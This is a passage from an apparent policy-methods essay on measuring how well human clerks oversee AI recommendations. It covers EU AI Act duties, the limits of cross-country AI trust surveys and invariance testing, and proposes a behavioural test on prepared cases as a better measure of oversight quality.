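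These duties were supposed to apply to systems of this kind from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 sets no measure of automation bias, no acceptable rate of missed errors and no test for overseers. Its wording does favour measuring behaviour, because it refers to automatic reliance. A high trust score would therefore be weak evidence of automation bias, and a low one would not rule it out, since a hurried clerk can approve every output without trusting any of them. The article also has no corresponding provision on under-reliance. An office that tracked only how often its clerks accept wrong outputs could improve its figures by encouraging them to reject almost everything.

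The Act is more specific about machines. Article 15 requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. To judge calibration, a benefits office needs to know the system's accuracy and how its clerks decide on outputs with known answers. The provider should supply the accuracy figure, although it may not hold for the office's own cases or language. The office will have to collect the data on its clerks' decisions itself.

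On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office announced that the government would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek international principles for keeping humans in control of AI, called the "Manchester Compact". The proposed themes include human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks, but not a measure of how well people oversee AI.

Governments that sign principles on human oversight of AI will probably want to know who is keeping to them. Trust polls would be a poor way to check, even though they are cheap, frequent and already available for dozens of countries, because a country whose citizens distrust AI may still have careless overseers. A better common measure would be to test overseers on prepared cases and record the share of wrong outputs they catch and the share of right outputs they reject. Countries could still set different targets, because the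 same mistake can do more harm in one place than in another.

### What each kind of claim needs

A change in survey results between years may not reflect a change in opinion. Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that a median of 34 percent of people across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI. In 2026 the median was 37 percent across 37 countries, but the added countries could account for the entire rise. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, more cautiously describes concern as growing "in some places". In the United States, where Pew asked the same question in June of both years, the share rose from 50 to 52 percent. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. If the 2025 margin was similar, the margin for the difference is about 2.5 points, so the rise may be due to chance.

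Correlations between countries are also easy to misjudge. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* matches the Melbourne data with the World Values Survey for 38 countries and draws implications for policy. Stanford HAI plots trust in AI against the share of workers who use it intentionally, with India and Nigeria highest on both. Equal loadings are enough for comparing a correlation within one country with the same correlation in another, but not for these two analyses, because they treat each country as a single point whose position depends on its average. If people in some countries agree more readily with survey questions, they will report both more trust and more use, and the country averages will correlate even if actual trust and use are unrelated.

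| Claim | Evidence it needs | Fallback if that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure:** people in A and B distinguish the same aspects of trust | Configural invariance, with a model that fits well in each country | Describe each country separately |
| **Correlation within countries:** trust predicts use more strongly in A than in B | Metric invariance and similar samples | State whether trust predicts use in each country, without comparing the strength |
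| **Correlation across countries:** countries with more trust use AI more | Comparable averages on both measures, or good reason to think that their biases are unrelated | Check whether the relation holds among people within each country |
| **Average:** people in A trust AI more | Scalar invariance, or partial invariance with defensible anchors; for a single question, interviews and wording experiments in both languages | Compare AI with other things that the same people rated, and state how large a bias would erase the gap |
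| **Change over time:** trust rose more in A than in B | The same countries, wording and interview method each time; invariance over time in each country; equal loadings between countries | Report only the direction of change in each country |
| **Oversight quality:** clerks in A catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs | Decisions on the same outputs, with known answers and similar working conditions | Audit a random sample of real decisions in each country and report the system's accuracy beside it |

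Equal loadings appear in the row on change because the same real rise in trust could otherwise look larger in one country than in the other.

The last row does not include a trust questionnaire. A questionnaire can help explain why clerks in one country miss more errors, but first someone has to establish that they do.

### When a decision can't wait

Few ministries will have all this evidence when they need to decide. Translating a scale properly, interviewing respondents and testing invariance can take a year, and during that time clerks will approve wrong recommendations. Those who think the invariance requirement is too strict are right that refusing to use any imperfect comparison also has drawbacks.

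Weak evidence is good enough for some decisions. Suppose a team of trainers must start in either A or B and will visit the other country a month later. If the ministry has no other reason to prefer one, a doubtful gap in trust is a slightly better guide than a coin toss, provided that the bias is no more likely to create a false gap than a true one. A mistake delays training in one country by a month. The same gap would be a bad reason to train clerks only in A, or to remove individual clerks from their posts.

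The ministry should also work out how large a bias would change its decision. If it would train clerks in A first for any gap above 0.1 points, and the observed gap is 0.4, a bias of 0.3 points would be enough to change the decision. Interviewing ten clerks in each country about the wording takes days and could reveal a fault of that size. The ministry doesn't need the comparison if its decision would be the same whatever the gap.

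A small test of behaviour is often quicker than repairing the questionnaire. Suppose 100 clerks in each country judge a set of prepared cases that includes 20 wrong recommendations, and they accept about 30 percent of the wrong ones on average. If clerks' true acceptance rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between the two countries' averages has a margin of error of about four points. The test could therefore detect a difference between 25 percent acceptance in one country and 35 percent in the other, and the ministry could have the result within a few weeks.
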